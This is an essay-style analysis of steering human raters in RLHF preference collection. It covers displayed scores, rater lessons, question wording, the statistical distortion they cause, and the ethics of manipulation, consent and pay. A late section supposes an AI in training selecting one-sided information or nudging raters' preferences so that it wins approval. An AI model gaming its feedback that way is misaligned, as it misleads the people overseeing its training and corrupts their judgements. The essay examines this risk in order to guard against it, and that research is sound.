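A better test would vary the weights used to calculate the displayed costs. All raters would see the same facts, such as the risk of a fall and how long the father could expect to manage at home. The costs shown to a random half of the raters would give more weight to safety, and those shown to the other half would give more weight to independence. A month later, all the raters would judge new pairs involving the same two values, with no costs on the screen.

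| What the display did | Do the two groups choose differently while they can see the costs? | Do they still choose differently a month later? |
|---|---|---|
| Helped raters apply their own values | No | No |
| Gave raters a number to follow | Yes | No |
| Changed raters' values | Yes | Yes |

Because both groups have the same facts, raters who rely on their own values have no reason to follow the designer's weights. New pairs in the second session prevent raters from repeating answers they remember. Some might still have learned to copy the designer's weights without agreeing with them, so the researchers should also ask raters what they would do for their own parents.

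A small lasting change would be hard to detect. If each person judged one new pair and opinion was about evenly split, a study would need roughly 1,600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Asking each person about several pairs would reduce this number, but it would still be far more than the nine or ten people per group in most of the steering experiments.

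Lessons for raters need a different test, because designers want the effects to last. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets from raters steered towards different preference models, since each dataset can contain information the other lacks. The same data could test the premise that raters have one fixed reward function. If they do, an algorithm should learn the same rewards from people taught to judge by score as from people taught to judge by opportunity cost, apart from differences that don't affect preferences under the score model.

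This comparison doesn't require anyone to know the true rewards, so researchers could use it for contested values. Disagreement between the two sets of rewards would be evidence against a fixed reward function, although it could also mean that one group learned its rule badly. Agreement would be good evidence for the premise only if the lessons used examples unrelated to the values in question. If both groups practised on examples with the same weights for safety and independence, they might agree because they learned those weights from the designer.

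## When steering raters is acceptable

Even if steering does not change raters' values, it changes the answers that paid workers give, for a purpose they may not know about, and developers then train AI systems on those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe rater training and interface design as essential tools for alignment, but their 2026 paper has no section on the ethics of steering people. That omission is understandable for a game in which the van's route harms no one, but it would matter more if developers used the same methods to collect judgements about medical advice or politics.

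*Informing* a rater means giving her true facts she would want, such as which cells are brick. *Instructing* her means openly asking her to judge by a stated rule, such as picking the path with the higher score regardless of her own opinion. *Manipulating* her means shifting her choices in a way that bypasses her judgement, such as by drawing the designer's favourite path in a more cheerful colour.

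### What counts as manipulation

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion as a way of influencing behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and is unwilling to force her. He could still charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, or make her feel guilty. Showing an inflated cost on a rating screen beside the path the designer dislikes would be a similar exaggeration.

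*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. Honest persuasion does that too, so a definition needs a further condition, and philosophers disagree about what it is. The idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning fits the cheerful colour, but it doesn't fit a rater who sees a false cost and picks the lower-cost path, because she has reasoned well from the number she was shown.

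Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as tricking someone into a mistake, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion. This covers the false cost but not nagging someone openly until they give in. Others define it as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging but not the false cost. For raters, deception seems the more serious risk. A designer who displays a guess as a fact takes away the rater's chance to question it, so it makes sense to count this as manipulation too.

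Much of the debate about influences like these concerns nudges. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is set up that predictably changes what people do without removing options or significantly changing incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a standard example. Thaler and Sunstein accept a publicity principle that officials should not use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public.

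In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens proposed a stricter test, that an attentive person should be able to notice each instance of steering. His reason was that people may know canteens use such methods in general and still fail to spot one. Displaying a number passes this test because a rater can see it and decide to ignore it, but rewording a question fails because she can't see that researchers chose the wording to move her answers.

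### Where the tested methods fall

| Method | Closest category | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score or opportunity cost | Informing | The designer selects which number to show |
| Lessons in a rule | Instructing | The lessons call the path that the rule picks "better" |
| Reworded question | Instructing, but vaguely | Raters may not realise which rule the designer wants |
| Simulated consequences | Informing | The simulation may be wrong or one-sided |

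The delivery display came close to only informing raters, because the numbers were true and nobody told raters to follow them. But each steered group saw only the figures that favoured one rule.

The researchers stated the rule openly in the lessons, and the final question named the quantity. But beyond instructing raters to follow the rule, they told them that the path with the higher taught number was always the better one, and marked other answers as incorrect. On some practice pairs, the score group and the opportunity-cost group received opposite verdicts, which can't both be true. It would have been honest to say "In this task, please pick the path with the higher score", changing the name of the quantity for the opportunity-cost group.

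Among the reworded questions, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is fairly transparent, since a rater can see what she is meant to consider. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" is closer to a nudge, because it looks like a request for an ordinary preference. Calling it manipulation seems too strong, since the rater still answers the question she reads. It is more likely to mislead someone who later treats the answers as plain preferences.

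### Following a rule without agreeing with it

After the comparisons, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the trained raters how often they had agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The table compares the raters' answers with how much the lessons raised accuracy under each rule.

| | Score rule | Opportunity-cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, training experiment | 4.2 | 6.3 |
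| Agreement, transfer experiment | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Gain in accuracy, training experiment | +21.8 points | +6.6 points |
| Gain in accuracy, transfer experiment | +26.3 points | −0.3 points |

The gap in agreement is more than three standard errors in the training experiment, and the researchers report p < 0.05 for the transfer experiment. The lessons changed choices most where raters agreed least. This isn't surprising, since untrained raters already leaned towards opportunity cost, but it means a large gain in conformance isn't evidence that people accept the rule.

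A score of 4.2 probably overstates support for the score rule. The two rules give the same result on many pairs, so even someone who rejected the score rule would often agree with its results. Raters may also have leaned towards agreeing because they were answering the people who had taught and paid them. A bias in the other direction is possible too, because raters who fully accepted the score rule may have been more likely to fail the comprehension survey.

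Raters in the score group of the training experiment still gave the explanations 5.8 out of 7 for helpfulness, so people can evidently find an explanation useful for doing the job without believing it.

Their choices are then like marks from an examiner told to grade only spelling, which are useful as long as everyone who uses them knows what they measure. Suppose 100 raters trained to follow the score rule judge the corridor pair, with logistic errors. About 95 pick the van that goes left, although many may think the other van drove better. An algorithm that assumes they judged by score correctly infers that the three coins are worth 3 in total. One that assumes they judged by opportunity cost infers that going left was better by about 3 points, when it was worse by 1.

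Raters who partly accept a rule may also apply it only some of the time. If they judge the corridor pair by score three times out of four and by opportunity cost the rest of the time, about 78 in 100 pick left. The score model then infers a gap of 1.3 instead of 3, which makes each coin worth about 0.4 instead of 1. This dataset doesn't accurately record either rule, and a designer who knows only the average level of agreement can't correct it.

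### When raters return the designer's guess

Outside an experiment, a designer has to guess the rewards to calculate any score shown to raters. If raters follow the score, their comparisons will reflect the designer's guess but appear to express their own views.

Suppose raters think a brick cell costs 2 and a white cell costs 1, but the designer guesses brick costs 5. One van takes a shortcut over two brick cells, and another goes around over six white ones. By the raters' values, the shortcut costs 4 and the detour costs 6, so the shortcut is better by 2. By the designer's guess, the shortcut costs 10 and the detour still costs 6, so the screen shows an opportunity cost of 4 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour.

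Raters either follow the displayed number or use their own values, with logistic errors in both cases. The algorithm is given the penalty for white road and has to learn the penalty for brick.

| Raters who follow the number | Raters out of 100 who pick the short cut | Learned cost of brick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 2.0 |
| Half | 45 | 3.1 |
| All | 2 | 5.0 |

If all 100 raters follow the number they are shown, the algorithm learns exactly the value that the designer put in, and the designer could mistake this for confirmation from the raters.

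Developers often hold back some of the raters' choices and test whether the learned rewards predict them. Here, that test would make the wrong rewards look more accurate than the right ones. When every rater follows the display, the wrong rewards correctly predict 98 per cent of the held-back choices. Without the display, the right rewards predict only 88 per cent, because the gap between the routes is smaller and raters make more mistakes.

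*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) identifies the same weakness when raters are under sustained strain. Testing against held-back choices can't detect the distortion if those choices come from the same affected people. The paper also warns that as AI models take over more of the judging, such a distortion may pass from one model to the next and become harder to trace.

Choices made without the display would reveal the problem, since 88 raters in 100 would take the short cut. A designer could also avoid much of the problem by showing "two brick cells" and "six white cells" instead of a cost. This saves the rater some counting but still lets her decide how bad brick is.

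The other methods let less of the designer's guess about the task into the raters' answers. A reworded question contains no prices. Lessons do contain prices, but these needn't match the designer's guess about the real task if the lessons use a different game, as in the transfer experiment. Both methods can still influence the answers through the choice of rule.

### Who chooses the rule, and who knows about it

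The researchers chose the target models in the delivery experiments and voted on the questions. A designer may prefer a rule for technical reasons, such as a simpler algorithm, but the rule can also determine which behaviour raters prefer. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had chest pain for a week. One answer reassures him, and the other worries him but gets him to see a doctor. Raters told to consider only immediate outcomes might favour the first, while raters who consider what each answer leads to would probably favour the second.

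Choosing between these rules means deciding what the chatbot should value. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* asks "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?", and that question should also cover which rule those people apply. Raters and the chatbot's future users both have a stake in the answer, but usually neither group helps decide it.

Agreeing to rate behaviour is also different from agreeing to be steered. In the display experiment, the researchers omitted the consent form by mistake, reported this to their ethics board and received approval to use the data. The mistake was unrelated to steering, and a signed form would have shown consent to steering only if it had explained that the screen might influence people's choices.

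Researchers have a reason to delay that explanation until after the study, because raters who know the hypothesis may change their answers to fit it. A developer who is only collecting training data isn't testing a hypothesis, so withholding the explanation is harder to justify.

Raters' time also matters. Everyone in the training experiment apparently received the same payment, although the lessons roughly doubled the length of a session, so trained raters earned about half as much per hour as the control group. A developer who didn't pay raters for the lessons would get better-fitting data at their expense.

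### The dispute over steering

Defenders of steering can borrow Thaler and Sunstein's argument that no way of presenting a choice is neutral, so designers who don't choose how to influence raters still influence them. For example, even a plain screen with the question "Which path do you prefer?" influences raters, because it shows the coins a van collects but not what the van could earn later.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied to Thaler and Sunstein in 2010 that when someone deliberately shapes another person's choices by means other than rational persuasion, those choices partly reflect the shaper's tactics instead of the chooser's own evaluation. With raters, deliberate influence also has a different statistical effect, because a designer pushes everyone the same way, while accidental influences may push people in different directions and partly cancel out. But a designer who knows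 that a plain screen misleads people and keeps it anyway has also made a choice, so this reply supports open influence better than it supports doing nothing.

The better argument for steering is that raters also lose out when their choices are misread. The rater who prefers the car that swerves clear of the wall doesn't want to teach an AI to scrape its paint. If the algorithm will treat her answer as a comparison of scores, she would presumably want to know, just as a voter wants to know how officials will count her ballot. Telling her isn't new, either. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes comparing responses according to a set of instructions as a standard way to collect feedback.

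Critics can still object that steering adapts people to an algorithm that is supposed to learn from them. A poor fit between a preference model and raters' choices is a useful warning that raters care about something the model leaves out. If a designer trains raters until the model fits, the warning disappears even if the problem remains. The volunteers who preferred a robot arm's lower-scoring movements gave this kind of warning. If they had always followed the score, the researchers would not have learned that the higher-scoring movements looked clumsy.

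Critics can also point out that raters have less power to resist than a shopper, who can walk past the fruit, because a rater who keeps disagreeing with the instructions may lose the job. A change in raters' answers can also affect everyone who uses the AI, whereas a canteen nudge affects one person's lunch.

I think the defenders are right that it is acceptable to inform raters or openly instruct them, but the critics are also right that neither makes the resulting choices a record of what people prefer.

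### When the AI chooses what raters see

So far, a person has designed the screen that raters see. The risk grows if the AI being trained also selects the information on it, because training reinforces whatever wins the raters' approval.

Suppose an assistant proposes travel plans and lists three consequences of each. One plan has four good consequences and six bad ones. If the assistant lists three of the good ones, a fact-checker would find no errors, but the rater would still get the wrong impression. Plans with one-sided lists win more comparisons, so the next version of the assistant produces more one-sided lists. This can happen without any intent on the AI's part.

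An assistant that can also talk to raters has more ways to influence them, such as asking leading questions or remarking on what most people prefer. It could earn approval by shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Hindsight simulation removes part of the incentive to influence raters by keeping the simulator separate from the conversation, but only if the assistant can't choose which simulated outcomes the rater sees.

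Designers of recommender systems face a similar problem. One approach is to predict how each recommendation would shift a user's preferences and penalise shifts that differ too much from those under a safe baseline. For raters, the baseline could be a fixed display that the AI can't alter. However, the penalty also discourages showing people information that changes their minds for good reasons.

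### Conditions both sides could accept

Openness need not make steering ineffective. Among the methods a designer could use without knowing the true rewards of the task, the score lessons in the transfer experiment had the largest effect, and they stated their rule openly. Defenders and critics could therefore both accept the following conditions:

- Tell raters which rule to apply and that it is a rule for this task, without calling the path it picks "better". Many raters only half accepted the score rule, and they should not have to pretend otherwise.
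- Show facts instead of costs where possible, and label any cost that depends on a guess. Raters can then correct the designer's prices instead of returning them.
- Hide the display on a random share of pairs and test the learned rewards on those. For lessons, which raters can't unlearn between pairs, keep an untrained group. Choices from steered raters alone can't reveal what the steering has distorted.
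- Try equivalent wordings of the same display, such as "loses 4" and "ends with 4 less". If choices change, raters are responding to the phrasing and not just the fact, which is the kind of variation that Ghafouri and colleagues argue a model shouldn't learn.
- Let raters answer "can't tell" and flag pairs on which they think the rule is wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option changes survey results dramatically, and without a flag, disagreement with the rule leaves no trace in the data.
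- Publish the rule, the question and the display with the dataset. Otherwise, a later user may assume a different rule and learn that driving away from the destination is good.
- Pay for lessons at the same rate as for rating, because the developer benefits from them.
- Have people outside the design team, including raters and users, review the target rule whenever the candidate rules favour different behaviour. Technical convenience is a poor reason to settle a question of values.
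- Keep the AI in training from choosing or writing the information that raters use to judge it. It would otherwise learn to produce displays that win approval, whether or not the behaviour deserves it.
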